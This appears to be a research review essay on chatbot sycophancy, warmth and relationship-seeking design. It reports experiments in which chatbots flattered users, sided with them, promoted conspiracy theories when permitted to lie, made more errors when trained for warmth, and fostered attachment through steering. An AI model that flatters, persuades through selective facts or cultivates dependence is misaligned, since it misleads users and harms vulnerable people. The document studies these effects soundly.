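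The more sycophantic chatbot made people at least as certain as the default one did, and more certain in tasks without a correct answer. It seems to have improved their accuracy less, though the evidence is weak. In a simpler analysis, it reduced errors by 0.10. Certainty can therefore rise without a matching gain in accuracy, so greater certainty doesn't show that someone has learned anything.

The last row comes from a separate question, which asked how sure people were that the right answer was above or below a set point, such as $1.50. Here the more sycophantic chatbot did polarise people, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their choices were about as far apart as without a chat, but each side was more convinced that it was right. This may not matter for a single decision, but people who are surer have less reason to ask anyone else later.

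The experiment shows little about how human bias changes the effect, because it recorded which way people leaned but not how strongly each person tends to favour evidence for their opinions. The gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly (by 0.26 standard deviations) than among the rest (by 0.10). Regular users may have learned to discount flattery, or they may differ in some other way. The design can't show a feedback loop, because participants made their choice only once, after the chat.

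### Political attitudes

People who care about gun control are more invested in their opinion than people choosing between milk and juice. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model, one with a version that affirmed their views, and one with a version that questioned their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

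Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the affirming version of the chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning version made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The default version did not make them significantly more extreme.

Iyer takes this last result to mean that the default model was not behaving sycophantically. But it may still have been, because in the experiment on decisions GPT-4o favoured the user's side by default and people's choices moved closer together anyway. A chatbot's effect on people is a poor guide to how sycophantic it is, because the same replies can contain both flattery and information.

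Conlon and Schwardmann describe Rathje and colleagues as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The default chatbot may therefore do no harm in politics, but there is no sign that it moderates political views as it moderated economic choices. This may be because people already know the usual arguments about guns, so a chatbot has less to add.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the affirming and questioning chatbots gave facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the affirming ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the questioning ones did. Without facts, the two did not differ. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments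 predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

Participants in the political experiments rated the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, which suggests they did not notice that the affirming chatbots were one-sided.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

If the selection of facts matters most, a chatbot that adapts its arguments to one person's reasons should be able to persuade that person in either direction. Research on conspiracy theories tests this with chatbots instructed to persuade. These chatbots argue for a set position whatever the user thinks, so the experiments are more about adaptation than sycophancy.

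Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied 2,193 Americans, nearly all of whom believed a conspiracy theory and explained why in their own words. A chatbot then addressed those reasons, using a GPT-4 model in one experiment and GPT-5.2 in the other. Belief in the theories fell substantially. It fell about as much when the researchers told people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, when they presented the chat as a debate, and when they halved the length of the replies. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or argument.

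A single tailored message also worked in place of a whole conversation. A chatbot can therefore change even a firmly held belief without a feedback loop, by giving a relevant answer to what the person wrote. This also counts against the idea, suggested by many accounts of motivated reasoning, that evidence cannot persuade people who believe conspiracy theories.

Most of these theories are old, and a chatbot can draw on decades of rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theory about the event by 7.0 and 7.5 points out of 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. It also lowered belief by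 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did.

Of the comparisons in these studies, the one with the list comes closest to isolating the effect of adaptation, though the list also contained no attempt to argue. After the attempt to assassinate Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the chatbot used less evidence and more often urged caution and asked questions. Stronger believers were no harder to persuade than weaker ones, and in the Kirk experiment their beliefs changed slightly more. Any lasting benefit is uncertain. People who had talked to the chatbot about Kirk were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy behind a later attack on a church, although a month on they scored 3.3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

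The same ability works in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
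|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, permitted to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, permitted to lie | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, permitted to lie | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, permitted to lie | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, the two effects were about equal, so the truth gave the chatbot no clear advantage on average. People also rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory. One participant began 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour and was 99% sure after the chat. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, that figure fell to 10%. On average, such corrections left people believing the theory slightly less than before the first chat.

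Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the effect of its promoting the theory by roughly two-thirds, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, mostly by using true statements selectively, like the truthful chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. But in the experiment on economic decisions, it followed the instruction to build up people's confidence in their leaning, and had a larger effect than GPT-4o. A model that resists spreading falsehoods may still side with the user when no falsehood is involved.

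### How far the result carries

The conspiracy experiments suggest that default chatbots did so well on the 30 decisions because they still gave people a fair number of arguments against the option they already favoured, and people were most likely to have missed those arguments. We should not expect the same result when a chatbot has few such arguments or withholds them.

The researchers wrote a short, fairly neutral opening message for each decision, which stated the facts and the participant's leaning, and 86% of chats began with it unedited. People therefore had unusually little chance to slant the question or leave out awkward facts, as they can when they describe a quarrel.

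The decisions also had little bearing on anyone's self-image. One task, for example, was to decide how much water to save for the second growing season. The moral and social decisions, such as giving money to a stranger, come closest to testing whether self-image matters. In those, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.16 in the other tasks. The difference between the two groups of tasks could easily be due to chance, so it is only a hint that the benefit weakens when a choice reflects on the person making it. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved.

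The conversations averaged three minutes and about nine messages. The narrowing was as large in people's last five decisions as in their first five, so repeated short chats didn't weaken it. But each chat covered a new subject, so nobody returned to the same worry night after night with a chatbot that had already taken their side in writing. Participants also showed no preference for the more sycophantic version, though a three-minute chat about savings may not show what a lonely or frightened person would choose.

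Finally, the result is an average. If a chatbot helped most people slightly and seriously misled one in a thousand, an experiment with 1,510 participants would probably include one or two people it had misled, and they would barely affect the average.

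## Warm, human-like chatbots and the belief that they have minds

In the experiments on decisions and political attitudes, people responded mainly to the information in a chatbot's replies. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that people's beliefs about what the chatbot is also matter. They suggest that users who come to see it as a companion with feelings and intentions may not notice when a reply deserves scepticism.

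This argument has three steps: the chatbot writes as a caring person would, the user attributes a mind to it, and the user then believes more of what it writes. Each step can happen without the next. For example, someone can find a chatbot endearingly human and still double-check its tax advice. People can also trust a tool without attributing a mind to it, as they do with calculators.

### Warmer models, more mistakes

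Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, examined how warmth affects a chatbot's answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

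Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions on trivia, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models dismiss the idea as a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

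For some questions, the researchers also added a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the chatbot or a mistaken belief about the answer.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm version, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
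| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |

Sadness widened the gap in error rates by about 4.5 points (11.9 − 7.4), while anger and happiness made no clear difference. Here, a human feeling interacted with a trained tendency. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had expected something like this, because people also find it harder to be blunt with a friend who is struggling. But they measured the chatbot's error rate, not anyone's beliefs, and the sadness was a line of text they had written.

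Of the 11 extra points in the warm versions' error rate when users state a mistaken belief, about 7.4 are errors that the warm versions make even when the user offers no opinion. The other 3.6 or so come from a stronger tendency to agree with the user's wrong answer, which is sycophancy in the strict sense.

Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so the researchers retrained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, the smallest, on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

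The rewritten replies were supposed to be as accurate as the originals, so it is odd that training on them made the models less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, so training a model towards one also moves it towards the other. Another possibility is that the people who rated answers during earlier training preferred warmth to correctness, but the experiment did not test this. All five models date from 2024. A developer who trained for both warmth and accuracy might avoid the trade-off.

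The warm version of a chatbot gives worse answers whether or not the user thinks it has a mind. Anthropomorphism would add to the harm only if it made people more likely to believe those answers.

### Where the impression of a mind comes from

Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, attribute the impression to conversation itself. They argue that recent language models equal or surpass many people at writing persuasively and with apparent empathy, inferring someone's traits from text, and conversing believably, although they lack real empathy or social understanding. Until recently, only people could do all this, so anyone who inferred a mind from fluent conversation was right. On this view, a chatbot can seem human without a face, a name or declarations of affection.

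Others put more weight on design. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "anthropomorphism" for users attributing human qualities to a machine, and "anthropomimesis" for developers building in features that imitate people. One can occur without the other, as when someone scolds a printer that nobody designed to seem human. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls the spread of such features in current AI the "anthropomimetic turn".

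The two views suggest different remedies. A company can remove a chatbot's human name or stop it from professing affection, but it can't remove fluency without ruining the product. Dohnány and colleagues regard human-like features as partly a commercial choice, and also expect the impression of a mind to grow as chatbots become better at conversation.

A chatbot's writing style seems to matter more than its photo or name. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment that varied whether a chatbot had a human photo, a human name and a human way of writing. The writing style did most to make it seem human, the photo had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had no effect on its own. This partly supports Peter and colleagues, but a chatty style is also something developers choose.

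In an article for general readers, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (2025), Peter and colleagues imagine a machine so seductive that people would not realise it was artificial. But people can find a chatbot human-like even when they know what it is. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. They told participants it was a chatbot and instructed GPT-4o not to claim human qualities, but 68% of participants still rated it somewhat or completely human-like.

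Participants were asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, yet 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly in a questionnaire. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that direct questions prompt people to endorse traits they would not otherwise have thought of.

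It is therefore hard to know how literally to take these ratings. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, cites a systematic review in which users regularly ascribed beliefs and intentions to systems while acknowledging that the systems had none, most reliably when a system used language and responded to their actions. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, allows that some of this may be harmless fun and role play but thinks that a significant number of users may "really *mean it*", since some have taken extreme actions after growing close to a chatbot. *Behaviourism's Revenge*, an essay published by Closer To Truth, predicts that sincere claims of AI consciousness will become common before theorists agree on whether to accept them. A few minutes' talk about food is also very different from conversations in which chatbots claim to be sentient.

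### Attributing a mind and taking advice

If thinking a chatbot has a mind makes people trust what it says, those who see more of a mind in it should take more of its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested this with 410 American adults in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. Participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw one presented as ChatGPT's and could then change their own. The answers presented as ChatGPT's came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was.

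Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 other mental states. The 20 ratings formed two groups. Those for intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, averaged 59, while those for experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12. The median rating for consciousness was 6, and 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating, which is another reason to be wary of the 75% figure from the ten-country survey.

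In one study, when an answer attributed to ChatGPT differed from their own, participants switched to it 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who rated it as more conscious did not switch more often. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings and switching were unrelated as if they rose together. People who rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience higher switched slightly less often.

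People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more often in the quiz. An experiment that only measures self-reported trust could therefore find an effect of anthropomorphism that would not appear in people's decisions.

Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs but did not change them, so something else may explain the link between seeing ChatGPT as intelligent and taking its advice. People who are comfortable with technology might both rate ChatGPT as clever and accept its answers, and people who often used digital assistants such as Siri did take more of the advice. The task also involved very little emotion. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing a chatbot can feel could matter more when the advice concerns relationships or mental health.

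### Making the chatbot more human at random

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each, and 58 people, mostly students, tried all nine combinations. The table shows changes in their ratings on a 7-point scale.

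| Change in the chatbot | Seemed more human | Trusted more |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | no reliable effect of competence | +1.97 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | no reliable effect of competence | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem human, but competence increased trust much more than warmth did. Warmth did not reliably change the effect of competence.

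Competence has less of an advantage over warmth among the chatbots people actually use. Most of the gain in trust came from moving from minimal to medium competence, and hardly anyone would choose a chatbot that struggles to be coherent. Moving from medium to maximal competence raised trust by only 0.34 points, less than moving from minimal to moderate warmth did. When every available chatbot is competent, friendliness could still affect which one people trust more. These were ratings, though, and Colombatto and colleagues' results show how far ratings can differ from behaviour.

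Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behaviour in a second experiment, with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like version of GPT-4o had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally at a varying speed, and was warm and curious about the user. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Afterwards, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with a real payoff.

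Participants rated the human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a 5-point scale, but did not rate it as more conscious, intelligent or competent. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to it as to the other version, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants wrote more messages to the human-like version. Human-like design raised reported trust among Brazilians, while one of the human-like versions lowered it among Japanese participants. These national differences are tentative because each version was tested on about 100 people per country.

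This study is the closest test of the whole argument, because the researchers assigned the design at random and measured both the impression and a form of trust. The results count against the idea that a human manner generally makes people trusting. They can't show what happens when someone becomes convinced that a chatbot is conscious, because the design did not change that belief. Handing over points is also different from accepting a claim. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots.

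Marketing research looks more favourable to human-like design. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* cites meta-analytic evidence that such design generally improves people's responses to robots and AI, although too much human likeness can make people uneasy. Those responses include satisfaction and emotional connection, which can increase without customers believing the chatbot more.

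### When flattery arouses suspicion

Training chatbots to be warm also makes them agree more with users. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found signs that combining friendliness with agreement makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adopted the participant's view, and two kept giving both sides. In each pair, one version also praised the participant and the other kept a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic participants rated the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

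| | Gave both sides | Adopted the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |

On its own, praise made the chatbot seem a little more authentic, and so did agreement. Together they made it seem less authentic than either did alone:

3.55 − 4.03 − 4.09 + 3.71 = −0.86

This negative interaction is between two chatbot tendencies, not between a tendency and a human bias, but it could still limit the harm. People seem to grow suspicious when a chatbot both praises them and takes their side. One participant compared such a chatbot to a "yes man", and 26 people expressed some scepticism about it. In the neutral version, some participants instead took agreement as a sign that their arguments were good.

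The evidence for this is thin. Sun and Wang found only an indirect effect on trust, through the authenticity ratings, and its confidence interval almost reaches zero. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 for friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81. Attitudes to driverless cars did not change overall. The share of people who kept or strengthened their original attitude was highest with the neutral chatbot that agreed (73%) and lowest with the neutral one that gave both sides (57%). However, this comparison was exploratory, and the average change was slightly larger with the chatbots that gave both sides.

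*Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an earlier study of 100 people, found that trust fell among those whose chatbot agreed with factual errors and rose in the control group. People may notice flattery more easily when they can check the facts. In experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues, where there was no fact to check, people trusted the agreeing chatbot more.

### Is it expertise that persuades?

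A simpler explanation for a chatbot's influence is that people believe it because they think it is knowledgeable. This would explain why perceived intelligence is linked to advice-taking, why competence has a large effect on trust, and why behaviour did not change in the six-country experiment, where the human-like chatbot did not seem any more capable. It also fits the finding that chatbots lost most of their effect on belief in conspiracy theories when they could not use evidence or argument.

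Labelling advice as written by a human did not make it more influential in Glickman and Sharot's study or in the quarrel experiments. If believing that a person wrote a reply doesn't increase its influence, believing that a chatbot is somewhat like a person probably adds little, at least for a single reply.

But users may perceive expertise in a chatbot partly because they anthropomorphise it. *The Embodied Hijack* describes research in which users took fluent text as evidence of understanding, even where the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise. Someone who judges a chatbot by its fluency, as they would a person, can overrate its intelligence without wondering whether it has feelings. On this reading, anthropomorphism does increase a chatbot's influence, but because users credit it with understanding rather than with emotion or consciousness.

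Experiments have shown that a warm, human-like style makes a chatbot seem more human, and that training a chatbot for warmth can make it less accurate and more agreeable. They have not yet shown that attributing feelings or consciousness to a chatbot makes people more likely to believe what it says. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited, and cite the country quiz as a result that does not support it.

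A direct test would have to change how strongly people believe the chatbot has a mind without changing anything it writes. Researchers could give each person an accurate account of the debate over AI consciousness that stresses either the arguments for it or the arguments against it. They would then show everyone identical advice about a worry of their own and measure how much their beliefs changed. Any difference between the groups would come from the belief that the chatbot has a mind, because the advice would be equally warm and competent.

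Even that would test only a first impression. A user who has confided in the same chatbot every evening for months may keep believing what it says because doubting it would feel disloyal, regardless of how intelligent or conscious they would rate it on a questionnaire.

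## A trial of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user

Attachment takes longer to form than a first impression, so researchers have to follow people for weeks to study it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied what they call relationship-seeking, a broad form of companionship-reinforcing behaviour that covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talk about the chatbot's own "self" and signs of interest in the user.

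### Adjusting the model from the inside

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to instruct it to be friendly, but a user can undo this by asking it to change its manner. Kirk and colleagues instead altered the calculations inside Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. An algorithm then searched for a single list of numbers, the steering vector, that makes the first kind of reply more probable when added to the activations at one layer, and less probable when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength:

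new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, the model is a default chatbot. At +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used these three levels plus −0.5 and +0.5, with about 400 people at each. In simulated conversations, strongly steered versions hardly changed their manner when the user asked them to, while models that had only been instructed to adopt a manner shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

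Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session. In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and answered more questions a month later.

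Participants rated each conversation and answered weekly questions about attachment on scales from 0 to 100. The main question was how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The others covered feeling understood by the chatbot, relying on it (wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions, or acting on what it had written) and feeling comfortable telling it personal things. People can rely on a chatbot without being attached to it, and sadness at parting is the measure closest to attachment as psychologists define it.

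### Enjoyed less, missed more

The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the trial where participants gave repeated ratings.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
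| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5, below the warmest setting, and people liked the warmest version less, perhaps because they found its displays of emotion excessive. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the level with the largest effects. The differences in the table would be smaller in a comparison with a default chatbot, because the relationship-avoiding versions were colder than the unaltered model.

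As the trial went on, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but became more attached to them. In the first session, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 3 points and ratings of the others had risen by nearly 4. Sadness at parting rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

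This worries the researchers because liking something is different from wanting it, a distinction drawn in research on addiction. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven to play long after the game has stopped being fun. If people come to enjoy a chatbot less but want its company more, they may keep giving it time that they would enjoy more elsewhere.

Kirk and colleagues accept that the pattern need not be harmful in itself. In a good marriage, the early excitement also wears off while the attachment deepens. But they are concerned that people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. They would expect it to grow in a healthy relationship.

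The evidence that attachment grew over the month is weaker than the evidence that warmth increased it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They may have been reacting to the end of a daily routine, which would also explain why sadness rose among users of the cold versions. Enjoyment fell by only 3 points out of 100, too little to resemble an addict's loss of enjoyment.

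The researchers also looked at individuals, and found that 23% came to enjoy the chatbot less while feeling sadder at parting, a pattern they call a dependency profile. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version fitted the profile, against 21% with a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra person for every 23. The difference was one extra person for every 11 when people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. But the classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so a one-point rise in sadness counts the same as a large one. Since enjoyment fell on average with the relationship-seeking versions and rose with the relationship-avoiding ones, more users of the relationship-seeking versions would fit the profile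 even if sadness had risen equally in both groups.

At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice those found after a single conversation, though people had not been randomly assigned between the two studies. Goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, so warmth alone does not explain them. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

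### Well-being after a month

People felt a little better (by 2.5 points) right after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm was probably small. Loneliness and social connection did not reliably differ either.

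The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. This suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than being harmed, though again people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

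After the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version also rated AI systems 11 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious or having feelings. A single conversation had no reliable effect on the second rating. This may be why Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, whose participants had one short chat, found that a human-like design did not make a chatbot seem more conscious.

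It is unclear how much of this is due to companionship alone. In tests across a slightly wider range of λ, from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Participants who used the warm versions therefore probably also received more agreement, and either the warmth or the agreement could have made them feel understood.

The trial offers little support for a feedback loop. The researchers fixed λ, so the chatbot's overall warmth could not increase as the user became more attached. The stored summaries, which let the chatbot adapt from one day to the next, had almost no effect on attachment, although people clearly noticed them. The chatbot could still respond to the user's mood within a single conversation, so the trial doesn't rule out a loop.

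The trial suggests how human preferences could shape training. Developers typically collect ratings of short, isolated conversations, which is when people find a relationship-seeking chatbot most appealing. Someone who chose between the versions using the first day's ratings would overestimate the relationship-seeking version's advantage almost threefold.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had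 a significant effect on any of the four.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the same trial, found that the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavier use, so it may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a person whose friends have moved away may be lonely and also have more time for ChatGPT.

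Phang and colleagues also found that participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, though they socialised less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there is no way to know whether they would have become less lonely without it.

The two trials seem to disagree about dependence, since Kirk and colleagues found that a warmer chatbot increased attachment. Differences in design may explain this. The trial with ChatGPT had about half as many people, and only 981 of the 2,539 recruited completed it. Its text version was also a poor comparison for the engaging voice, because an automated check found that the text replies included affectionate or personal touches more often than the replies of either voice. Feeling sad that a week of chats is over is also much milder than emotional dependence.

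Phang and colleagues report better results for voice users than Fang and colleagues do in their later paper. They report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for how long each person had used ChatGPT. This adjustment is risky because the type of chatbot may itself affect how long people talk, so comparing people with equal hours can produce a difference that is not an effect of the chatbot they were assigned. The later paper's finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

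Outside the trial, Phang and colleagues automatically labelled more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Even in this group, most conversations showed hardly any signs of emotional involvement. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of the group, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, emotional involvement stayed level or declined for most people and rose for a small number. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more of these signs. This part of the research is correlational, and most of it comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.

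If the harm is concentrated in so small a group, an average over a thousand volunteers will mostly miss it. The questionnaires may miss some of it too. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 young adults about dependence on chatbots. The 74 who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing measures, including the two from which the trial took its questions about dependence and problematic use. Many participants described dependence as handing over tasks and losing the ability to do them, which has little to do with affection.

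### Does attachment style matter?

Dohnány and colleagues expected both anxious and avoidant people to be especially susceptible, but the 2026 evidence fits that expectation better for anxious people than for avoidant ones.

In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a standard attachment questionnaire. Users higher in attachment anxiety were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT, for example by finding it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people. They also trusted it more and were more likely to change their behaviour because of it. Users higher in avoidance trusted it less.

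The researchers also had usable chat histories from 105 people, mostly with versions of GPT-4o. More anxious users used more emotional words, referred to themselves more and wrote more about the future, even though many of their requests were for homework help or information. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on how people describe themselves. A company could therefore also guess at a user's insecurities from ordinary requests.

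The role of avoidance is harder to interpret. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 people who use AI companions, which are chatbots designed for close relationships. Among avoidant users, lonelier people reported more intimacy with their companion, while among securely attached users, lonelier people reported less. Results for anxious users were mixed. The survey covered only people who already used a companion, so it left out avoidant people who want nothing to do with one.

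An avoidant person might also use a chatbot without trusting it much. In interviews by Lin and Hou, avoidant students described turning to ChatGPT when their feelings were strongest, to avoid being vulnerable with a partner, and one called it a crutch. Securely attached students used it to sort out their thoughts before talking to someone. There were only seven interviews, none with an anxiously attached student.

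These studies show that attachment style is correlated with how people use chatbots, but they don't show that a chatbot's behaviour affects anxiously attached people more. Ciriello and colleagues found that attachment style changed the link between loneliness and intimacy, but they did not vary the chatbots' behaviour. A survey described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* did not vary it either. The survey found that anxious people formed much stronger bonds with AI if they also tended to see it as human, which is an interaction between two human traits.

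In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead had 110 users of AI companions talk to the same plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week the two sets of impressions began to converge. People seem to bring their own way of relating to whichever chatbot they talk to. But the study had no warmer chatbot for comparison, so it can't show who would have responded most to warmth.

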